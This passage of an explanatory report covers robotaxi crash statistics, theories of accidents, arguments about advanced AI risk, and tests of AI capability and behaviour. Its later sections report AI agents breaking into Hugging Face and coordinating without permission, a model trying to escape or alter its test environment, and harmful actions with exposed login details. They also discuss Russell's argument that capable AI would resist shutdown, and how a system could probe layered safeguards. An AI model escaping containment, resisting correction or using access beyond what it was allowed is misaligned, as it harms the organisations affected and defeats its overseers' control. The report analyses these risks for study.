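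The researchers' judgement about police reports matters much more. Of the 64 crashes, they were confident about only 25 and marked 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one, while counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample, however trivial, would make it 83% higher, at 7.4 per million miles. But according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), people fail to report around half of all crashes, so the full human rate would be about 8 per million. Even the highest count therefore doesn't put Waymo's rate above the human one, provided that human drivers' unreported crashes are as minor as Waymo's.

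Waymo's cars also seldom caused the crashes. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human drivers, but with so few crashes this difference may be due to chance.

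### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark (the 95% range was 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and no type was significantly more common.

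The figures on Waymo's website run to June 2026 and use the same method, but no journal has reviewed them. They show 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off any airbag, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, so the evidence on serious injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths.

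Waymo has an interest in these results, but outsiders can repeat the calculation from NHTSA's crash reports and Waymo's published data files, and the insurers' institute reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Everyone depends on Waymo for the mileage. If the company overstated its miles by a tenth, the study's 68% would become about 65%, so only a very large error would erase the difference.

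### Which human drivers to compare with

The two sets of researchers disagree most about how often human drivers crash. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, about a fifth of that.

Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. NHTSA's economists estimate that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the police figure by nearly half to allow for them. That adjustment accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. It is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and reporting rates may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

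In San Francisco most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. The insurers' study used the whole built-up region around the city, while Waymo weights its human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, mainly dense ones where people crash more. Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a robotaxi in the city centre should be compared with other cars there, but it relies on a model of local crash risk. Waymo's advantage in the city is 90% for injury crashes by its own count, 76% by that of the insurers' study, and 35% for all police-reportable crashes.

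Neither comparison corrects for speed limit or time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by either for these cities. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the insurers' study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers', and driving at night is usually more dangerous.

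Driverless cars also often have nobody in them, which makes an injury in a crash less likely however well the car drives. About half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. If those crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, the study's 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74%. Some of this difference is a real benefit, because an empty taxi on its way to a customer can't injure its driver. Waymo's airbag figures are a useful check, since the airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

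Driverless cars can also be held to a stricter standard than the average human driver, since that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. About 30% of American road deaths involve an alcohol-impaired driver, and if such drivers cover few of the miles, the death rate without them would be about 0.77 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need about 390 million miles without a death, instead of 272 million, to show that it matches that rate. When Waymo tests its software on individual conflicts, it uses a stricter standard, which is a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Waymo can't turn that model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

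The right comparison depends on who would otherwise be driving. A city assessing whether robotaxis make its streets safer should compare them with the average human driver, because that is who they replace. A careful, sober person deciding whether to take a robotaxi home should compare it with a better-than-average driver.

### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash rates don't count dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In 2025 the school district in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases.

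Waymo changed the software and filed a recall in December 2025. According to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), the company reported updating all 2,895 affected cars by 17 November 2025. But most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that date. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

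Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year according to surveys of bus drivers. Waymo's cars may do it less often per mile, but nobody has comparable counts. Regulators are worried because the cars kept doing it after the company announced a repair. In one case a person may have made the mistake. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an aggregator's report, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January and drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

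The same month, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Head Topics reported that the car was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Waymo said the car braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, by its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate may be correct, but it assumes the human was also going 17 mph when the child appeared. A careful driver might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough.

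Freeways have been a worse problem. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

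California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban six days later. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the construction zone incidents had happened after Waymo's corrections, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in its other cities.

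The published safety comparisons can't settle whether the DMV overreacted, because they leave out freeways. The insurers' study excluded freeways because Waymo wasn't driving on them without a human at the time. Waymo leaves them out of the figures on its website, saying it has too few freeway miles. A good record on city streets is some evidence about freeways, but a mistake at 65 mph among road workers is far more dangerous than the same mistake at 25 mph.

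The Burlingame incident also involved three cars at once, as one would expect when a whole fleet runs much the same software. Similarly, Waymo's cars stalled at darkened traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. These failures have so far been more of a nuisance than a danger.

### Companies that don't publish their mileage

No federal rule requires companies to report how far their driverless cars travel, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) says Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers the figure. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the insurers' study, nearly all of them in 2023. Without mileage, the researchers couldn't tell whether that record was good or bad. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the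 path of one of its cars, which dragged her along the road.

Raw counts are misleading for the same reason. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California by 19 November 2026 involved a Waymo, but Waymo has far more driverless cars on the road than anyone else. The Los Angeles Times's *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from federal data, that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while its crash rate per mile fell.

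Tesla is the most important gap in this comparison. It started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. It sent crash reports to NHTSA, but in the early ones it withheld the descriptions of what had happened as confidential. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, some of which assume that a car has these controls. The inquiry, set out in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), doesn't cover crashes.

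Tesla publishes crash rates for the driver assistance in its ordinary cars. But a human supervises that system and can prevent crashes, so the rates measure the car and the person together. They are little help in predicting how safely a Cybercab would drive on its own. Waymo's results are no substitute, because Tesla uses different sensors and software.

### The case for deploying early

If human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year, then more people die each year that a safer machine is held back to be perfected. Kalra and Groves (2017) made this argument in *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND study. They modelled American road deaths over several decades under different assumptions about how quickly driverless cars would spread and improve. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.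 In nearly all the futures they tried, the early policy saved more lives within the first couple of decades. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

If driverless cars that are 10% safer than people did a quarter of American driving, they would prevent about 900 of the current 36,640 road deaths a year. If cars that are 90% safer are ten years away, waiting for them would mean about 9,000 more deaths. Early deployment might also shorten the wait, because developers learn from the miles their cars drive.

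The calculation also shows how the argument could fail. If the 90% version did the same quarter of all driving, it would save about 8,200 lives a year. If an early car caused a scandal that delayed the better one by little more than a year, the delay would cancel ten years of the early car's benefit. The public has little tolerance for deaths caused by machines, and Teoh and colleagues point out that one crash each was enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes.

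Showing that a car reduces deaths by 10% would take about 25 billion miles of driving, roughly ninety times as far as Waymo's cars have driven so far. Human drivers would have about 270 deaths over that distance. A fleet that was 10% safer would have 27 fewer, which is only just more than chance could produce at the usual 95% standard. A regulator who followed the early policy would therefore have to rely on injuries, airbag deployments and simulations, and assume that deaths fall in proportion.

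This objection is now much weaker for Waymo, whose cars seem to have roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same streets, so they are no longer just barely better. It still applies to a company that has published no mileage. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, responded to the insurers' study in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

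Robotaxis could also add traffic. Waymo argues that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. That understates its case in one way, because a car with a fifth of the human crash rate would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip taken instead of a bus ride or a walk puts another car on the road without replacing a human driver, so it will probably add a little risk.

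Early deployment also puts people at risk who, unlike robotaxi passengers, did not choose it, such as children getting off a school bus in Austin. Even if total deaths fall, driverless cars will kill some people whom a human driver would have missed. Governments routinely make similar trades in road policy, as when a city changes a junction and moves traffic to other streets. But residents can usually vote out the people who made the decision, which they can't do with a company.

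Regulators can limit where and when driverless cars operate without banning them. In late 2025 Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined. California's order of November 2026 barred the cars from freeways, where they had kept failing, but still allowed them on city streets. Under such limits, some people will travel with a human driver instead, who may be more dangerous. Nobody can yet say whether human drivers are more dangerous on freeways, because neither Waymo nor the state has published a crash rate for the driverless cars there.

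## Theories of accidents, and whether advanced AI would fail in the same way

California was able to keep Waymo's cars off its freeways because their mistakes there had done little damage and the company obeyed the order. Some researchers think that a serious failure of advanced AI could be too large to recover from and too hard to stop. The two best-known theories of how large accidents happen, by the psychologist James Reason and the sociologist Charles Perrow, make this argument easier to judge.

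### Reason's layers of defence

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, describes two ways of responding to a mistake. People who take the "person approach" blame carelessness or forgetfulness, and respond with poster campaigns, retraining and discipline. People who take the "system approach" expect errors even in the best organisations, and ask why the defences against them failed. The Safe System approach to road safety rests on the same idea.

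Hazardous technologies have several layers of defence, including alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained operators and written procedures. James Reason compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, except that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice covers it. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

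Some holes come from "active failures", the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from "latent conditions", which earlier decisions by designers and managers create and which can lie dormant for years. In the Tempe crash, the operator's watching a television show was an active failure, while Uber's decision to put one person in each car instead of two was a latent condition. Reason thinks nearly all accidents combine the two. He expects safety work to achieve most when it deals with latent conditions, because people can find those in advance, while the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

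Layers give great protection if they fail independently. If each of four layers fails once in 100 times, all four would fail together once in 100 million times (100 × 100 × 100 × 100). But if a single event, such as a power cut, disables all four once in 10,000 times, accidents will happen about 10,000 times more often than that calculation suggests. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that the idea of redundancy shapes how regulators assess all complex technical systems, so a wrong assumption about independence could make a dangerous machine look safe.

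Reason's theory is better at explaining accidents than at predicting them. After any disaster, investigators can find a hole in every layer, because the hazard got through. The theory gives no way to tell how many layers are enough, or which of an organisation's many latent conditions will matter.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In March 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led the reactor to shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

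In *Normal Accidents*, a book that grew out of a paper on this accident, Perrow attributes such events to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways no designer expected and no operator can follow. The other is tight coupling. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for hospital staff, explains that in a tightly coupled process each step must finish within a certain time once the process has started. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely brings down the rest. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow predicted that in such a system small failures will sooner or later combine and spread faster than anyone can intervene, however hard people try to prevent it.

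Reason wants stronger layers of defence, while Perrow warns that each added safeguard makes the system more complex and may cause a new kind of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A *Book Review* on an Ohio University site describes another difficulty. Operators need the freedom to act on their own because the system's parts interact unpredictably, but those parts are also tightly coupled, so someone at the centre needs to control them all.

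Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recommends building systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. He would abandon a technology if that is impossible and the worst outcome would be catastrophic, as with existing nuclear plants.

The theory is hard to test, because Perrow counts an accident as "normal" only if everyone was trying hard to be safe. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because managers there had not tried, and Fukushima's operator later admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Even Three Mile Island may not qualify. Perrow wrote that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard, and that, alarmingly, trying harder might not have been enough. He may be right, but his own examples are mostly accidents in which people did not try hard to be safe.

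### High-reliability organisations

The main reply to Perrow came from social scientists at Berkeley and the University of Michigan. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, that did complicated, dangerous work under time pressure and almost never had a catastrophe.

According to Reason, these "high-reliability organisations" follow an ordinary chain of command in quiet periods. In an emergency, the experts on the spot take control and hand it back afterwards. This is one way to resolve the conflict between freedom and central control, though it depends on everyone sharing a clear goal. Staff also expect errors, rehearse familiar failures and try to imagine new ones. When something goes wrong, they look for a fault in the whole system instead of making a local repair.

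The research shows that people can run some complex, tightly coupled systems safely for a long time. It doesn't refute Perrow, because he predicted that accidents would inevitably happen at some point, not that they would happen often, and the organisations had gone only "several years" with almost no catastrophic failures.

Airlines provide stronger evidence. Commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to a review of a book about airline safety investigators (Downer, 2017). In 2025, airlines had one fatal accident in roughly 5 billion miles by IATA's count and one in 10 billion by ICAO's, assuming an average flight of 1,100 miles. By these figures, flying is at least 5,000 times safer per mile than it was in 1929.

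Engineers could not have made airliners this reliable by testing alone. To build a system that fails only once in 10,000 hours, they must foresee whatever might happen in that time, including odd combinations of weather, metal fatigue and software inputs. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as from 99.99% to 99.999%, makes the events they must foresee ten times rarer. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, puts the average time between failures of an airliner's critical systems at more than a billion hours. A hundred test aircraft flying nonstop would take over 1,100 years to fly that long. Manufacturers instead spent decades investigating failures and close calls and accepting findings of fault. They also changed their designs slowly, so that lessons from one model still applied to the next.

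Organisations can lose the habits that make them reliable. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out its bolts, and Downer reads this as a sign that Boeing's culture had decayed. Air traffic control was one of the original models of high reliability, yet the FAA did not move the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport even though it had records of close encounters there.

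Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that aviation's practices transfer to other technologies much less easily than people think. AI developers have no stable design to learn from, since they release new models every few months, often with abilities that earlier ones lacked. But they have plenty of small failures to study, because hundreds of millions of people use their products.

### The argument that advanced AI is different

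People who think advanced AI differs in kind from ordinary automation doubt that its developers could learn from accidents as the airlines did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made an influential version of this argument in 2019. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more pessimistic one.

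Copies of a model share its faults. Suppose that a million copies are running and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a serious error. If the errors are independent, there will be about one a day, and a day with a hundred will practically never happen. If every copy makes the same error whenever some rare condition occurs, the long-run average is still one a day, but nothing will go wrong for about 2,700 years on average, and then a million errors will happen at once. Real systems fall between these extremes. A perfect safety record is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when failures happen together.

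A 2026 break-in gives some support to this concern. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined in. The agents shared a design, but they had also exchanged messages and so influenced one another.

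But ordinary software can also have the same fault in many copies, and people can recover from it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and engineers restored most of them within days. Every 737 MAX had the same flawed software, and regulators grounded them all.

Grounding worked because aircraft don't resist it, but Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a sufficiently capable AI system would resist being switched off. He starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. People can't specify everything they care about, so the objective will be wrong in some respect. A machine that plans well will try to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its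 objective once it is off. This doesn't require fear of death or a desire for power, since staying on is useful for almost any goal.

Yann LeCun argues that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that self-preservation would arise anyway, as a means to whatever goal people give the machine. That seems right for a machine that puts a single objective above everything else, but machines don't have to be built that way. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them. Today's language models also don't have a single written objective. Developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and can train them to accept correction too. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such training reliably produces the goals developers intend,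 because it shapes a model's behaviour without developers understanding how the model works inside.

If a system did try to avoid correction, Reason's model would need changing. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a critical study, notes that the metaphor stresses randomness rather than deliberate action. In the example of four layers that each fail once in 100 times, a random hazard gets through all four once in 100 million times. A system that could try each layer separately, and keep its progress after getting past one, would need about 100 attempts per layer, or 400 in all. People would still have about 400 chances to notice, if something records the failed attempts and someone checks the records.

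Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might get only one chance. Developers can safely test an AI system while it is too weak to escape their control, but the safeguards matter most once it is strong enough to escape. By then, conditions will have changed, and a mistake could be final. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repair. After the first MAX crash, by contrast, people were still alive to investigate, though they acted too slowly to prevent the second.

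Whether lessons from weaker AI systems will apply to stronger ones seems to be the most important part of the argument, and the most uncertain. Airlines have learned a great deal from close calls. AI developers could learn from weaker systems first if abilities grow gradually and weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones would. But if a more capable system hides faults that a weaker one would reveal, the close calls will be misleading. Nobody knows how to measure in advance how far the lessons will carry over.

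The pessimistic conclusion requires all three parts. Shared faults that people can correct cause an outage or a grounding. A single agent that resists correction may still be easy to contain. A failure with no second chance probably requires a system that is both widespread and hard to stop.

Road deaths have none of these features. Crashes are largely independent of one another, cars don't resist being recalled, and people can try something else even after a very bad year. The road record would look the same whether the danger of a rare, shared and uncorrectable failure were much larger than road risk or much smaller.

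### The case that AI is a normal technology

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will take care of the risks of AI. Russell answers that this culture works when people point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them, so it is odd to cite it as a reason not to point them out. That is a good reply to complacency, but it doesn't settle whether familiar safety methods would be enough.

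Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think advanced AI would probably fail in the same way as earlier technologies. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. Better AI methods take time to become useful products, and adoption then depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because companies and regulators will want evidence that a system works before trusting it with anything important.

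Robotaxis fit this description. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and all of Waymo's driverless miles since then are less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a single year. Unsafe operators, such as Uber and Cruise, have also faced consequences for their mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences around a model rather than expect developers to make the model itself safe. These defences include monitoring, audits, limits on what the model can access and mechanisms that halt it when something goes wrong. They correspond to the layers in Reason's Swiss cheese model, so the argument depends on how independent they are and whether the AI system searches for weaknesses in them.

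The Hugging Face break-in exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's case. It happened during a developer's own test, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. AI companies are the first to use their own most capable systems, and they have strong commercial reasons to use them widely. But the episode ended much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. After the isolation failed, OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and outsiders published a detailed account of what had gone wrong that other developers can learn from. The episode is evidence that ordinary safety engineering can fail with today's agents and that people can still recover when it does.

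The two sides also recommend opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience and many developers, partly because control by a few companies would create single points of failure. Perrow preferred many independent producers in other industries for similar reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. If one uncontrollable system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, having more developers makes it more likely that someone builds one.

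### Whether the required steps have happened

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a University of Tunis preprint dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi treats the case for catastrophe as a sequence in which AI improves itself in a runaway process, becomes far more intelligent than people and then turns out to have lethal goals. The mathematician I. J. Good described the runaway process in 1965. El Louadi says that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment that was both lethal and intractable in the sixty years since, and that this absence should make people more sceptical.

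For most of the past sixty years, Good's idea could not really be tested, because no computer could write a useful program, let alone design a better AI system. The period is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests.

His two charts are weak evidence too. One shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in the computing power used for training, C, rather than from measured results. He used a known formula in which a model's error is proportional to C raised to a fixed negative power. If C grows exponentially, the logarithm of the error must fall in a straight line. The chart would have looked the same even if AI systems had begun discovering better training methods. The other chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 as spending rose. Scores on that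 test can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

Events in 2026 have made part of his account outdated. He wrote that humans controlled every important step in developing AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with his picture of AI systems as passive products of human engineering. It is also hard to describe the Hugging Face agents, which coordinated for days without permission, as mere "statistically trained artefacts".

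The runaway process, in which AI systems rapidly accelerate their own development, has not appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in September 2026 that the best score on its index of model abilities had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That rate should have increased if the process were under way. No AI system has yet shown lethal goals that people couldn't correct either, but it would be unreasonable to demand that as proof, because it wouldn't be available until the catastrophe was happening.

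El Louadi also argues that models flatter their users, which looks like too much deference rather than the ruthless pursuit of goals. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because flattery may be what earns high ratings in training. That would fit Russell's worry that machines will pursue a measure of what people want at the expense of what they actually want. His example is social media algorithms that learned to manipulate users' preferences to get more clicks.

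### Present AI as a factor in catastrophe

El Louadi divides the risks of AI into observable ones, such as job losses and the concentration of power, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that the two can be connected without any superintelligence. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, though it may not be able to destroy humanity's prospects itself. Ord's usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

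They describe several ways existing AI could lead to such catastrophes. An AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear states and make a first strike more likely. Recommendation algorithms that spread falsehoods could make the public less willing to accept vaccines or quarantine in a severe pandemic. Companies racing one another could neglect safety and still be neglecting it when they build much more capable systems. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, and on Ord's definition a permanent global dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives.

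Misinformation during Covid shows that some of these links are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the overall argument as a hypothesis. In their diagram of the routes, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. They warn that any ranking based on it is "speculative at best", because the diagram doesn't show how strong each link is. They also set aside the ways AI could reduce the same risks, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines, so the argument can't establish whether existing AI makes catastrophe more likely overall.

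Their argument weakens the idea that reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe are separate projects. Rules that made companies test their products properly, or made recommendation systems less likely to spread falsehoods, could do both. How much they would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on the strength of the links between present harms and catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

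## Tests of advanced AI systems and incidents involving them

Researchers have measured a good deal about AI systems, but nobody has measured how strongly today's harms lead to catastrophe. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, so there are now incidents to examine as well as tests.

### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what an AI system can do. Testers give the system tasks with answers they can check and the tools it needs, usually switch off any safeguards that would make it refuse, and count how often it succeeds. A behaviour test measures what a system does when it has a chance to act against its operators' wishes. For example, testers might give it a job that it can finish only by opening files it has no permission to read, and count how often it opens them.

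AI testers need to measure both capability and behaviour. A model that can't break into a server is harmless in that respect whatever its tendencies, but one that can is safe only if it behaves well or something stops it. A driving test mostly measures capability, and nearly everyone who texts at the wheel could pass one. The cameras in the naturalistic studies recorded behaviour.

An autopilot that worked half the time would be useless, but an AI model that succeeds in half its attempts to break into a computer is dangerous. If the attempts are independent, the model has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

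### Task horizons and their ceiling

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures AI capability in units of human time. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt them and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

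METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In spring 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the model usually fails and tasks that it usually completes, and it was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models to fail.

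The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set and testing software in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons probably reflects this feature of the tasks, but progress beyond 30 minutes does not.

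On 20 November 2026, METR raised the ceiling of its tests by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who described the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that measuring those capabilities was also becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when tasks called for judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

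Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but a computer can't check whether a research question was well chosen. Benchmarks have the same bias because testers prefer tasks they can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this bias is why data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than the charts imply. He finds that the length of the tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts would have predicted.

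Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders must rely on METR for much of this.

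This finding complicates the steady trend in Epoch AI's index, which covers released models, while METR's estimate also covered models that Anthropic had not yet released. A doubling is well short of a runaway process, but a runaway process would look like this at the start. The doubling could also be temporary, and METR noted that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

### Tests of behaviour

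Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each model it releases, describing how it tested the model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, gives results for two behaviour tests. According to a Russian news report, *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), the model tried to escape its isolated test environment, or to change that environment's settings, in 1.5% of runs without the usual safeguards. Anthropic classed all of these cases as minor because the model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done. In another simulation, where the model had access to what looked like login details for a public software library, it took potentially harmful actions in about half the runs.

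Testers build these situations to provoke misbehavior, so neither 1.5% nor 50% is the rate at which the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The complacency experiments similarly packed several failures into every ten minutes so that there would be something to measure. The simulation result is also hard to interpret because the model suspected it was in a test in about a third of cases. It might have been more careful if it had thought the situation was real, or less careful if it had thought nobody was watching.

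CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after its agents had caused an embarrassing incident, but such a large difference suggests that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the conditions its developer chooses.

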